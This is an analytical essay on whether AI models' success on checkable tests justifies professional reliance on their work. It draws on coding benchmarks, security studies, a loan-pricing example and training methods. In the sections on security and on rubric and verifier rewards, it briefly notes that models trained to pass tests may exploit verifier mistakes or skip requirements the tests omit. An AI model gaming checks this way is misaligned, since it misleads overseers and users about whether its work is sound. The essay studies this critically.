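# Whether functional correctness justifies trusting AI outputs in law, finance and medicine

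## What functional correctness means and what it is asked to prove

An output is functionally correct when it passes the tests someone has set for it, regardless of its other qualities. A program that sorts lists is functionally correct if it returns every test list in order, and a tax calculation is if its total matches the answer key. The term comes from software engineering. Functional correctness became a common measure of artificial intelligence when large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT, started to write computer code.

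AI models now do extremely well on tests in mathematics and programming. Lawyers, lenders and physicians use the same models for a different kind of work, where an error may lose a client the case or deprive a patient of the right treatment, and may stay hidden for years. Success on the tests seems like a reason to rely on the models there too, but the strength of that reason depends on several separate claims that are easy to confuse.

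### From matching text to running tests

Researchers used to grade machine-written code mostly by comparing its text with a reference solution. This works badly because very different programs can do the same job, while changing a single character may make a program do something else. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced OpenAI's Codex model and argued for running the code instead. Following earlier work on translating code, they counted a program as correct if it passed a set of unit tests, which are small automatic checks that feed it an input and compare the result with the expected one. Their main reason was that human developers judge code this way. They also found that incorrect programs often scored higher than correct ones on BLEU, a standard measure of text overlap.

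HumanEval applies this definition to 164 programming problems, each with a short English description and an average of 7.7 unit tests. The problems are handwritten because the model had trained on much of the public code on GitHub, which already holds solutions to many published exercises. One problem asks for the sum of the odd numbers in the even positions of a list, counting from zero. For the list 5, 8, 7, 1, the answer is 12, since 5 and 7 are in positions 0 and 2. *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro and Devanbu, 2025) shows a wrong solution that checks the odd positions instead. It returns 1 for the same list, so the test rejects it. Yet the language model CodeLlama 7B gave this wrong program a higher probability than the right one, and asking the model how confident it was did not help identify the right one either.

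A language model can give a different answer each time it runs, so Chen and colleagues needed a score that allows for several tries. They used pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers passes:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of answers the model generates for a problem, c is the number that pass, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k answers that contain no correct one. Suppose a model writes 10 programs and 3 of them pass. For one try, C(7, 1) / C(10, 1) is 7/10, so pass@1 is 0.30. For five tries, C(7, 5) is 21 and C(10, 5) is 252; the fraction is about 0.08 and pass@5 is about 0.92. A benchmark score is the average of these values over all the problems. (The tempting shortcut, 1 − 0.7 to the fifth power, gives 0.83 here, and Chen and colleagues show that it is biased.)

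Pass@k gives full credit for one success among k tries and ignores the failures, so allowing more tries can raise the score from 0.30 to 0.92 without the model getting any better. On HumanEval, Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one try and 70.2% with a hundred. Chen and colleagues point out that the higher figure assumes an oracle that knows the tests and picks a correct answer. They also generated a hundred answers per problem with a version of Codex that had extra training. At least one answer passed the tests for 77.5% of the problems, but the answer the model rated most probable was correct for only 44.5%. A physician choosing among five treatment plans, one of them good, has no unit tests to identify the good one.

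### Tasks, checks and reliance

A HumanEval problem is a verifiable task, which means that a program or an answer key can check the result quickly and objectively. Working out the monthly payment on a loan is a verifiable task in finance. The nonprofit evaluator METR uses verifiable tasks in its best-known tests. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes these tasks as self-contained and well specified, mostly in software, with success criteria that a program can score. Many related tasks can't be checked this way. Chen and colleagues also trained a model to describe code in English, but they had no automatic way to grade the descriptions, so they read 1,640 of them themselves. The descriptions often left out a detail, such as the requirement to round to two decimal places. Contract summaries can also omit details in this way.

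A verifier is whatever checks an output. In medicine it may be the answer key to a licensing examination, or a senior physician who reads a junior's discharge letter. Mathematics has an unusually strong verifier in Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* presents 68 problems that were still open in August 2026, which AI systems must prove or disprove in Lean within a fixed budget. Lean can check these proofs without an answer key, which nobody could have written because the problems were unsolved.

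A specification states what an output must do. Ribeiro and Devanbu define correct code as code that adheres to its specification but, like nearly everyone in the field, count code as correct if it passes the reference tests. Tests cover only part of a specification. When *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added more tests to HumanEval, single-try scores fell by up to 19.3%. In law, a specification could be a client's request for a lease clause that lets the tenant leave after two years on three months' notice. A program can check that both numbers appear in the clause, but not that a court would enforce it.

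A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems; FinBen is one for finance. A score depends on both the model and the test setup, so the headline number alone can badly mislead a reader. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, gives a score of 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the same model 62.7% on the organisation's semi-private tasks, using its standard harness (the software that connects a model to the test).

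A hallucination is invented content that a model presents as fact. The best-known examples come from law. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (Perrett, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) notes that even a premier firm has filed court papers that cited non-existent case law.

Reliance means acting on an output without redoing the work behind it. A nurse who gives the dose a model calculated is relying on the model, but much less, or not at all, if the nurse first recalculates the dose and compares the results. Reliance accounts for most of the time AI can save a professional, since a user who repeats all the work gains only a second opinion.

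### The argument in six premises

Developers often present test results as evidence of professional ability. Perrett and colleagues cite OpenAI, which reported that ChatGPT 5.2 matched or outperformed human workers on 74.9% of the questions in GDPval, a benchmark that compares the model's work with samples from people in knowledge jobs. They also cite research in which Anthropic, another developer, argues that current models could in theory take over around 90% of the work in finance, management, law and administration. In its GPT-6 Astra announcement, OpenAI reports near-perfect scores in mathematics and later invites users to delegate with greater confidence in the model's "judgment". OpenAI supports that invitation with claims about how well the model understands users' intentions and stays within its task, not with the mathematics scores, but a reader can still easily take those scores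 as a reason to trust the model's judgment.

Written out in full, the inference from passing tests to relying on professional work needs six premises:

1. AI outputs pass the checks on checkable tasks.
2. Passing the checks means that an output is right in the respects that matter.
3. The skill carries over to professional tasks that nobody can check cheaply.
4. The remaining error rate is low enough for the stakes.
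5. Someone or something will catch the errors that remain.
6. People may rely on a source that is reliable enough.

The conclusion is that lawyers, lenders and physicians may rely on what the models produce.

Premise 1 is very strong. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which many consider the greatest unsolved problem in mathematics (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*). Two months earlier, GPT-6 Astra had scored 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics. The title of METR's latest survey begins *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and adds that they are getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

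Premise 2 is less secure, even in mathematics. Landymore (2026), in *Mathematicians Can't Make Sense*, describes experts still struggling to follow the solution that OpenAI's agents found to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Mathematicians can live for a while with a correct proof that nobody understands, but a judge who must give grounds for a ruling needs to understand the reasoning behind it. Data analysis offers a plainer case. Perrett and colleagues gave ChatGPT Codex 5.2 the instructions from a 2016 statistics competition and collected 20 analysis scripts. Three scripts failed to run. Five others ran but produced wildly wrong estimates, so a check that tested only whether the code runs would have passed them.

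Premise 3 depends on how similar verifiable tasks are to work where success is harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, identifies the central question as how far progress on the first carries over to the second. It may carry over poorly partly because of how models are trained. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can tell success from failure, but it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to show. METR warns against reading its results as a forecast for whole jobs, because most jobs involve other people and aims that no algorithm can score. Skill is somewhat uneven even between two checkable fields. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks,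 but not on software engineering*, reports that Astra scores a record 170 on the mathematics part of an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI, and 164 on the software part, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167. These gaps are small and by themselves do little to weaken the premise.

Premise 4 combines a measurement with a judgment. How often a model errs is a matter of fact, though an average hides how consistent the model is and how severe its errors are. Whether that rate is "low enough" depends on how much harm an error does and who bears it. Premise 5 concerns the model's surroundings rather than the model itself. In 2021, Chen and colleagues warned that Codex could suggest code that looked correct but did not do what the user intended, and that novices might be the most exposed. They added that better models might make it harder to guard against automation bias, the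 tendency of people to accept a machine's output when they should question it. If they were right, progress on premise 1 could weaken premise 5.

No test score can establish premise 6, because it is a claim about what people may do. Philosophers disagree about whether trust requires more than reliability.

The importance of each premise varies by case. The argument can skip premise 3 when the professional task is itself checkable, such as adding up a balance sheet. Premises 4 and 5 can partly substitute for each other. If a model errs in 5% of cases and review catches four out of five errors, errors remain in 1% of cases, and a hospital might accept that rate but not 5%. Direct evidence can also replace much of the argument. A trial that compares a model with physicians on realistic cases is relevant to medical reliance regardless of the model's ability in mathematics. A false premise would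 therefore mean that the test results do not justify reliance, though other evidence still could.

### A loan script and a lending decision

Suppose a bank asks a model to write a script that prices one-year loans to small businesses. The interest rate has to cover the bank's cost of funds, the expected loss from defaults, and a margin. If funds cost 4%, the chance of default is 3%, the bank loses half the loan in a default, and the margin is 2%, the rate is 4 + 1.5 + 2, or 7.5%. The bank's programmers test the script on this case and a few dozen others, and it passes every time, so Premise 1 holds.

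Those tests check only the script's arithmetic. If one borrower in ten in this trade defaults, the expected loss is 5% and the rate should be 11%. The script will still return 7.5% and pass, because it takes the 3% default rate as an input. Premise 2 requires the script to be right in the respects that matter to the bank, and that depends on the default rate, which no unit test checked.

A loan officer then asks the same model whether to lend $200,000 to a particular bakery, which sells most of its bread to one hotel. This question has no answer key. If the bank lends, it must wait to see whether the bakery repays, and even a repaid loan may have been a bad risk. If the bank refuses, it never finds out whether the bakery would have repaid. The passing script is evidence about the advice only if premise 3 is true and skill at coding a formula goes along with skill at judging a borrower.

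A default also costs the bank far more than a good loan earns, $100,000 against a margin of $4,000. Suppose the model is right about nineteen borrowers in twenty, and the twentieth is a default beyond those the price already covers. The nineteen good loans earn $76,000 in margin, which is less than the $100,000 lost on the default, so an adviser with 95% accuracy loses the bank money and premise 4 fails.

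Premise 5 concerns the officer's review, which might catch the model's errors. The officer can spot a wrong sum in the memo, but to spot a wrong judgment about the bakery, they would have to look into the hotel's finances and the terms of its bread contract, which is most of the work the bank hoped to save by using the model.

Premise 6 remains even if the advice turns out well over several hundred loans. If the bank turns down a bakery owner, the owner may want to know why, and the model's record with other borrowers does not contain the reason. Whether the bank may still act on the advice depends on what it owes the owner as well as on how often the model is right.

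## What passing a test shows about an output

Premise 2 is that an output which passes its checks is right in the respects that matter. This should be easiest to defend for software, because a programmer can run the code on as many inputs as time allows and see what happens. A lawyer cannot test a contract this way before the parties sign it, so if the premise is doubtful for code, it is probably more doubtful for contracts.

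### How a wrong program passes

Tests check only a sample of the cases a specification covers. Suppose a landlord's software needs a function that counts the days between two dates, to work out rent. The specification covers every pair of dates, but the tests might cover thirty. A function that treats every fourth year as a leap year passes any test with dates between 1901 and 2099, when that rule is correct. It goes wrong in 2100, which is not a leap year, and a 99-year lease signed today runs past then.

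If the tests are a random sample of the inputs a program will meet, it is easy to work out how often they miss a fault. A program that fails on a share p of inputs passes n independent tests with probability

(1 − p)^n

HumanEval has about eight tests per problem. A program that fails on 1% of inputs passes all eight 92% of the time, but would pass 300 tests only about 5% of the time. Careful testers are more likely to find a fault because they choose awkward cases, such as an empty list or a date in late February. Attackers search for the input that fails, so even a fault on one input in a billion can matter a great deal.

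Testing more inputs doesn't help if the tests check the wrong property. The date function could be correct for every date and still take a minute per tenant, and a test that compares only the answers won't detect the delay. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines changes that coding agents (AI models that edit and run code on their own) proposed to make software faster. Only one fix in nine included a test of the performance it was meant to improve. In most of the fixes that projects accepted, the tests also passed on the old code. Such tests may show that a change broke nothing, but they aren't evidence that it made the program faster.

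### What maintainers would accept

In March 2026 METR published a study of how often code that passes its tests is good enough to use. METR used AI solutions to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects, where solutions are graded by running tests. In an actual project, a maintainer reads each proposed change, called a pull request, and decides whether to merge it. METR recruited four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 AI pull requests, most of which had passed those tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each one.

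Maintainers are not always consistent, so METR also gave them 47 human pull requests that the projects had merged years before. They accepted 68% of these. METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%, so a model with 34% of its work accepted scored 50%. These adjusted rates averaged about 24 percentage points below the automated score. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the pull requests that passed the tests.

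Some of the rejections were for poor style or ignoring a project's conventions, which a client who only wants working software might forgive. In others, the maintainers found errors that the tests had missed. The change did not fix the reported problem, or it broke other code.

METR does not claim to have found a fundamental limit on what the models can do. Each model had a single attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after feedback, and METR thinks better prompting might remove many of the faults. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025. The models did have one advantage, because the maintainers ignored missing tests, which they would normally require.

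Newer models have been graded on a similar standard, though not on the same tasks. For Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks from their own projects, along with criteria for whether a solution was fit to merge. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 45.5%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%. The score is a weighted total over many criteria and drops to zero if a solution fails an essential one, so these percentages are not merge rates. Cognition also sells a coding agent and set out to make the tasks hard, but the results still make it unlikely that the gap METR found has closed.

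A maintainer's approval is also an imperfect check. While auditing its tasks, Cognition found a security hole in code that a project had already accepted. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) reports that projects merged 73.5% of the AI pull requests it studied, all of them meant to reorganise code without changing what it does. Projects merged some that introduced new security warnings, with no visible discussion of security. The merge rate is probably high both because agents do better in ordinary use than in METR's study and because busy maintainers look less closely than paid reviewers.

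### Requirements that no one states

Code can do everything its user asked and still be unfit for use, and security flaws show this most clearly. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) started from 150 real vulnerabilities. They removed the code that contained each one and asked an agent to write it again at three scales: a function, a whole file, or a large part of the project. The instructions for these 450 tasks describe what the software should do and never mention security. Two hidden test suites grade the result, one by checking its functions and the other by replaying an attack against the running program.

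Wu and colleagues validated the test suites on the original code. The vulnerable version had to pass the functional tests and fail the security tests, while the repaired version had to pass both. So every scenario has at least one program that is functionally correct but unsafe, and the benchmark measures how often an agent writes such a program.

The six frontier models passed the functional tests on 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks. Claude Fable 5 had the highest rate of code that was both functional and secure, at only 25.1% of tasks, even though its developer's safety filters blocked some of its attempts. The other five ranged from 16.4% to 24.7%. A user who accepted any code that passed the functional tests would usually have accepted a known type of vulnerability.

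In one failure, the model Kimi K3 had to rebuild a service that imports archives of files written in YAML, a common text format for data. The specification required it to parse each entry as YAML but did not specify how. Kimi K3 read eleven related files, wrote a 207-line program, tested it with 33 checks of its own and fixed a bug with corrupt archives. The program passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. Kimi K3 had used the parser's default setting, which lets a YAML file specify which kinds of program object to create. Someone can exploit this by uploading a file that makes the server create objects its owner never intended. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol chose the parser's safe setting and passed both suites.

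The models did best where the defence is part of writing code well. On memory errors, where the remedy is often to check that an index is within bounds, 34.3% of attempts were both functional and secure. On information exposure, where the program reveals data it should withhold, 0.7% were. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that a programmer can see the need for a bounds check in the code itself, whereas which data to withhold is a policy that depends on who will use the software and who might attack it. They suggest that training agents to pass tests may have contributed, since it doesn't reward meeting requirements that the tests omit.

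These rates do not estimate how much AI-written code in general is unsafe, because Wu and colleagues deliberately picked difficult cases in which human programmers had already made the mistake. They did not test people under the same conditions. Some of the team also work on Alibaba's Qwen models. They tested one Qwen model that had helped write the specifications and tests, and it ranked in the middle of the models tested. They did not test GPT-6 Astra or other later models.

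Asking for secure code helps. When Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for code free of plausible vulnerabilities, GPT-5.6-Sol's rate of functional and secure solutions rose from 24.7% to 46.2%. Two other models gained about 16 points and a fourth gained one. The reminder barely reduced functionality, which may be a sign of progress, since Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* that security hints lowered older models' functional correctness by about seven points. But most tasks still failed, and the reminder, which left the agent to work out what to be careful about, did almost nothing for information exposure.

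People who consult professionals leave out just as much. Someone who asks a lawyer to draft a will seldom adds that it must be valid, and a patient who asks for something to help them sleep may not mention the other tablets they take. Part of a professional's job is to supply the requirements the client didn't know to state.

### Tests that contradict the task

Tests can be wrong as well as incomplete. SWE-Bench Pro is a coding benchmark in which a model must add a feature to an existing project so that new, hidden tests pass and the old ones still do. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of those tasks, in which an automatic filter flagged 286 as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher reviewed the flagged tasks and judged 27.4% of the benchmark broken.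 Experienced software engineers, five to a task, also reviewed them and judged 34.1% of the benchmark broken. OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%.

The flaws distort scores in both directions. Some tests reject correct work because they require a detail missing from the instructions, such as a particular function name. Others check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution passes. The engineers identified this second flaw as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. Some instructions also omitted requirements or pointed toward the wrong behaviour. OpenAI attributes much of the problem to the fact that developers wrote the tests to confirm one particular change, after long discussions that are not shown to the model. An equally good alternative may therefore fail.

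Some of the passes probably don't show that the model solved the task. If about 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that passes 80.3% of all tasks must be passing some broken ones, and those passes make up at least about 10% of all tasks. A model can pass a broken task because its tests check too little, or because the model guesses or remembers a detail that an overly strict test requires.

OpenAI has an interest in SWE-Bench Pro because its own models are scored on it, but it has now withdrawn its recommendation that other developers use the benchmark. It had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, which also had problems. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model could not solve consistently. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, most often tests that were too strict.

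This does not seem to undermine METR's study, which used the same benchmark, because METR checked for it. The maintainers in that study also reviewed 31 solutions that had failed the automated grader, covering 27 problems, and found that the grader had rejected valid work on only one problem. The figures differ so much partly because OpenAI looked only at problems that its model kept failing, where bad tests are likely to be more common.

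Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that every published coding leaderboard include an audit trail. The trail would list the hidden requirements that the tests assume and give a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. A hospital or bank choosing a model could then at least see what the score measured.

### Seventeen scripts that ran

Perrett and colleagues, whose 20 statistical scripts were discussed earlier, offer an example closer to professional work. They reused a contest that asks for a treatment's effect on the people who received it, in 7,700 datasets. The organisers had simulated the treatments and outcomes, so they knew the true effects. Contestants had to write a single script from a description, without ever seeing the data.

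Perrett and colleagues measured the typical error of each of the 17 scripts that ran, in standard deviations of the outcome. On this scale, a treatment effect of 0.8 counts as large. The five worst scripts had typical errors of about 3, 1,160, 2,573, 112 billion and 219 billion.

The script with the largest error made a conceptual mistake about weights. Suppose that sicker patients are more likely to get a drug. A direct comparison would then make the drug look harmful, so statisticians give more weight to those untreated patients who resemble the treated ones. If patients of some type have a chance p of getting the drug, each untreated patient of that type gets the weight

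p / (1 − p)

When p is 0.8, the weight is 4, because four such patients get the drug for every one who does not. Each untreated patient therefore counts as four treated ones.

The script used this formula but applied the weights to the treated patients. When a patient is almost certain to get the drug, p is very close to 1 and the weight is enormous, about a billion for a p of 0.999999999. Such patients are rarely untreated, so these weights do little harm in the untreated group, but they can be common in the treated group. The script multiplied the weights by the gap between each patient's actual and predicted outcomes, so ordinary prediction errors grew into billions. Every line was valid code, and the script wrote out an estimate with upper and lower bounds, as the instructions required.

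A test on one dataset with a known answer, or a glance at the result, would have exposed this mistake. Less dramatic errors are harder to catch. According to Perrett and colleagues' notes on the code, three other scripts handled the weights properly but fitted linear models, although the instructions said the relationships were not linear. None of the three produced any of the five absurd results, so an analyst who did not know the true effects would have had little reason to doubt their output.

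The eight scripts that called a ready-made statistical package did reasonably well, with errors similar to those of middling human contestants. But their 95% intervals contained the true effect less than 95% of the time.

Perrett and colleagues tested one model with one prompt, and later models may well avoid these mistakes.

### Better tests and better training

The obvious reply is to write better tests, which models can now help with. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored* (2026) compares tests by Claude with two collections of human-written ones. The methods include undoing past bug fixes to see whether the tests fail, and planting small bugs to see how many the tests catch. Claude's tests were broadly comparable on every method. If good tests become easy to produce, projects can have many more of them and will be less likely to miss an ordinary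 fault.

Testing is less useful for requirements that nobody has thought of. Human programmers wrote and tested much of the software from which Wu and colleagues took their vulnerabilities, so testing as well as humans do is not enough to prevent such flaws. A model that overlooks a requirement while writing the code may also overlook it while writing the tests. Kimi K3's 33 checks did not reveal the danger in its YAML parser.

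Training can make an agent more likely to look for unstated requirements. In *SecureVibe*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared two agents on tasks where both had written working code. The less secure agent was less than half as likely to plan and test effectively for the hidden risk. They then trained that agent's model, the fairly small Qwen 3.5 35B, to identify unstated security requirements and write tests for them. In one version, the model also earned a full reward for passing both functional and security tests, and half that for passing only the functional tests.

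The results varied widely by benchmark. On tasks that involve building web applications from scratch, the share of solutions that were both functional and secure rose from 18.5% to 33.9%. On tasks that involve adding features to existing projects, the best version improved from 13.3% to 15.3%, hardly more than the variation between runs. The training also helped with types of weakness it had not covered, raising the rate on 78 such tasks from 7.7% to 19.2%. Ordinary coding improved slightly too, so the security gains did not reduce functionality overall.

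Wang and colleagues could reward security because other people had already found the vulnerabilities and written tests for them. Law, finance and medicine have records of past mistakes that could serve a similar purpose, but it is much harder to turn a misjudged loan or a missed diagnosis into an automatic test than to replay an attack on a server.

### What a proof leaves open

Formal proof removes the sampling problem. A programmer writes the specification as a mathematical statement, and a proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if the program satisfies that statement for every possible input. No attacker can find an input that violates the specification if the checker is sound and the real system behaves like its mathematical model. This is the strongest case for premise 2. Formal proof should become practical for far more software as AI systems get better at writing proofs.

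The proof shows whether the program satisfies the formal statement. If the statement for the day-counting function contains the full calendar rule, no one can prove that the faulty function satisfies it. But if its author also believed that every fourth year is a leap year, the proof succeeds and the rent is still wrong in 2100. A statement can also match its author's intention but require too little. For example, a sorting program that always returns an empty list satisfies the requirement that its output be in ascending order, so the author also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

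With legal language, people also disagree about what the statement should be. The lease discussed earlier lets a tenant leave after two years on three months' notice. On one reading, the tenant can give notice in month 21 and leave at the end of month 24. On another, the tenant can give notice only after two years and must stay until the end of month 27. A developer could prove that a lease-management program follows one reading, and a court could still adopt the other.

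People can check a formal statement by trying it on examples, deriving its consequences to see whether any are absurd, or asking an expert to read it. The statement is often much shorter than the program, so reading it is a better use of an expert's time than reading the code. But the examples still cover only some cases, and the expert can overlook a requirement just as the programmer did.

How much doubt remains after an output passes a test depends on the subject. Many open problems in mathematics have short statements whose meaning mathematicians settled long ago, so a proof that Lean accepts leaves little doubt that the problem is solved. Some software requirements are nearly as clear. "The program never writes outside its own memory" means much the same for every program, so engineers can reuse one formal version. But rules about who may see which data differ between organisations.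 Before anyone can prove that a hospital's record system protects patients' privacy, the hospital has to decide, for example, whether a receptionist may see a psychiatric diagnosis.

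## Whether skill on checkable tasks carries over to professional work

Even a perfect test is evidence only about the task it tests. Premise 3 is that the skill a model shows on checkable tasks carries over to professional tasks that are hard to check. People often make a similar assumption about each other, for example that a student who is brilliant at mathematics will probably cope with a law degree. The assumption is riskier for AI models because developers train them most intensively on the tasks that are easiest to check.

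### Why checkable tasks improve first

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei argues that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He calls this "verifier's law". Many tasks, such as sudoku, are much easier to check than to do. Others are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether it does people any good. Wei expects AI to solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify.

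On this account, verification is easy when a task meets five conditions. The table shows whether a function with unit tests, a contract clause and a treatment plan meet them.

| Wei's condition | Function with unit tests | Contract clause | Treatment plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes, once the programmers accept the tests | Partly: the two sides want different things from it | Partly: guidelines cover common cases, but patients' priorities differ |
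| A check takes seconds | Yes | No: minutes for a lawyer's opinion, years for a court's ruling | No: days to years |
| Many checks can run at once | Yes, thousands | Only as many as there are lawyers to read them | Only as many as there are patients to treat |
| The result closely tracks quality | Mostly, apart from gaps in the tests | Poorly: most clauses never reach a court | Poorly: a patient may recover despite a bad plan |
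| Solutions are easy to rank | Yes, by the share of tests they pass | Only by opinion | Only across many similar patients |

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, makes a similar argument in *Verifiability*. He argues that older software automates tasks people can specify, whereas AI can also automate tasks they can only verify, because a model can practise those. To practise, the model must be able to start again, make many attempts and get an automatic reward for each. A doctor can't restart a patient's illness to see whether another drug would have worked better. For tasks without such practice, Karpathy thinks progress has to come from imitation or from the "neural net magic of generalization fingers crossed", and premise 3 relies on that generalisation.

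### How the training works

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is the main form of this practice. *Let Execution Do the Teaching* (2026) gives a small example in which a model must write a C++ program that validates phone numbers. A verifier compiles the program and runs twelve pass-or-fail checks on things such as invalid characters, length and country codes. It then gives a single reward based on how many checks the program passes.

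In a common method called GRPO, the model writes several programs for the same task and the verifier scores each one. The method then compares each program with the rest of its group:

A = (r − m) / s

Here r is the program's reward, m is the group's average reward, and s is the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose four programs pass 12, 9, 9 and 6 of 12 checks, and the reward is the share passed. The rewards are then 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5, with an average of 0.75 and a standard deviation of about 0.18. The best program gets a value of about +1.4, the worst gets about −1.4, and the other two get 0. The method makes the model more likely to write programs like the best one and less likely to write programs like the worst. If all four had earned the same reward, the model would have learned nothing from the task, which is one reason it helps to be able to rank solutions.

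The method doesn't require example solutions, so the model can become better than the people who set the tasks. But it does require a huge number of graded answers. In a fairly small experiment, *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trained each model on 40,000 problems. Eight attempts at each problem would mean grading 320,000 answers. A lawyer who spent ten minutes on each would need about 27 years of full-time work.

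### Testing transfer directly

In a paper at ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference, Hu and colleagues tested whether the gains from this training carry over to other fields. They used 16 benchmarks: four in mathematics, seven in programming and five they call knowledge-intensive. The last group covers law, finance, medicine and checking statements against tables.

Researchers compared 18 public models trained with reinforcement learning against their earlier versions. On average, the models gained 2.9 percentage points in the fields they had trained on and lost 3.2 points in other fields. Training on mathematics, code or both raised mathematics scores by 11.1 points and code scores by 5.8 points, while scores on knowledge-intensive tests fell by 0.3 points.

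These models differed in many ways besides their subject matter, so Hu and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained three copies of one small model with the same settings, one on mathematics, one on code and one on knowledge questions from other subjects. Training on mathematics also improved the model's code, but training on either mathematics or code made it worse at the knowledge-intensive tests.

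Results varied widely around the averages. Eight of the 18 public models got worse even in their own field, and 12 got worse outside it. Some scores are so low that they may mostly reflect whether the model answered in the expected format. For example, one model scored 3.3% on the medical test PubMedQA before finance training and 1.3% afterwards. The test asks for a yes, a no or a maybe, so guessing would get about a third of the questions right.

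The copy trained on knowledge questions further complicates the result, because it improved at mathematics but got worse at the knowledge-intensive tests. Mathematics training may therefore have failed to help with those tests more because of how little knowledge a small model stores than because of a lack of transfer.

The study is fairly good evidence that training on mathematics and code does not by itself make a model better at law or medicine. It is weak evidence about today's leading models, which are far more capable than the largest model tested (32 billion parameters) and are trained on many more kinds of task. However, Hu and colleagues found that the gap between trained and untrained fields grew with model size and longer training, so greater scale may not solve the problem. All five knowledge-intensive tests have answer keys, so even a good result on them would not have shown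 how well models do work that is hard to check.

### Rewards for answers that no program can check

Developers don't need to rely on transfer if they can build rewards for other fields. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues do this with rubrics, or lists of criteria for a good answer to a particular question. A grader model judges the answer against the criteria, and the training method turns the result into a reward. Suppose a patient asks about sudden chest pain. The rubric might give five points for telling them to call an ambulance, three for asking what medicines they take and two for plain language. An answer that tells them in plain language to call an ambulance, but doesn't ask about medicines, would earn seven out of ten.

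Gunjal and colleagues compared rubric-based training with training in which the grader gives each answer an overall rating. Their best version scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations, and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. These gains are relative, so a 31% gain would raise a score of 30 to about 39. HealthBench itself uses rubrics, which may have favoured a model trained on them, so the smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is more independent evidence that the training helped.

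The method depends on the rubric including everything important and on the grader being able to recognise it. If the chest-pain answer also recommended a dangerous medicine, it would still earn 7 out of 10 unless some criterion penalised that. Unstated security requirements cause the same problem in code.

A generative verifier is a model that compares an answer with a reference answer. It can recognise that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" mean the same thing, whereas a program that matches text would reject the first if the key has the second. Su, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, used a 7-billion-parameter verifier to train another model of the same size. The trained model beat the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Instruct by 8.6%, and the improvement extended to seven benchmarks unlike the training data.

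This approach needs a correct reference answer and a verifier that can accurately check the model's answers against it. *Reinforcing General Reasoning Without Verifiers* points out that the model in training may learn to exploit the verifier's mistakes. It proposes dropping the verifier and training the model to give the reference answer a higher probability. This matched or beat training with a verifier on several tests of general knowledge and science, but it still requires the reference answer. A hospital could supply one for a diagnosis that a later biopsy confirmed, but it would struggle to supply one for the question of whether a frail 85-year-old should have an operation, because good surgeons disagree about such cases and the answer depends partly on what the patient wants.

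### Evidence that the skill does carry over

The leading models have improved in many fields at once, which would be surprising if their skills were narrow. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra leads in web browsing, cybersecurity, science and professional work as well as software engineering. But many of the tests behind such claims also use checkable tasks. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark is more useful here because experts judge the finished work.

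*GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including lawyers, financial analysts and nurses, in nine sectors of the US economy. OpenAI has released 220 of the tasks. Gizmodo reports that professionals from the same field compare a model's work with a human professional's without knowing which is which, and rate the model's work as better, as good or worse. They can therefore consider qualities that no program could check.

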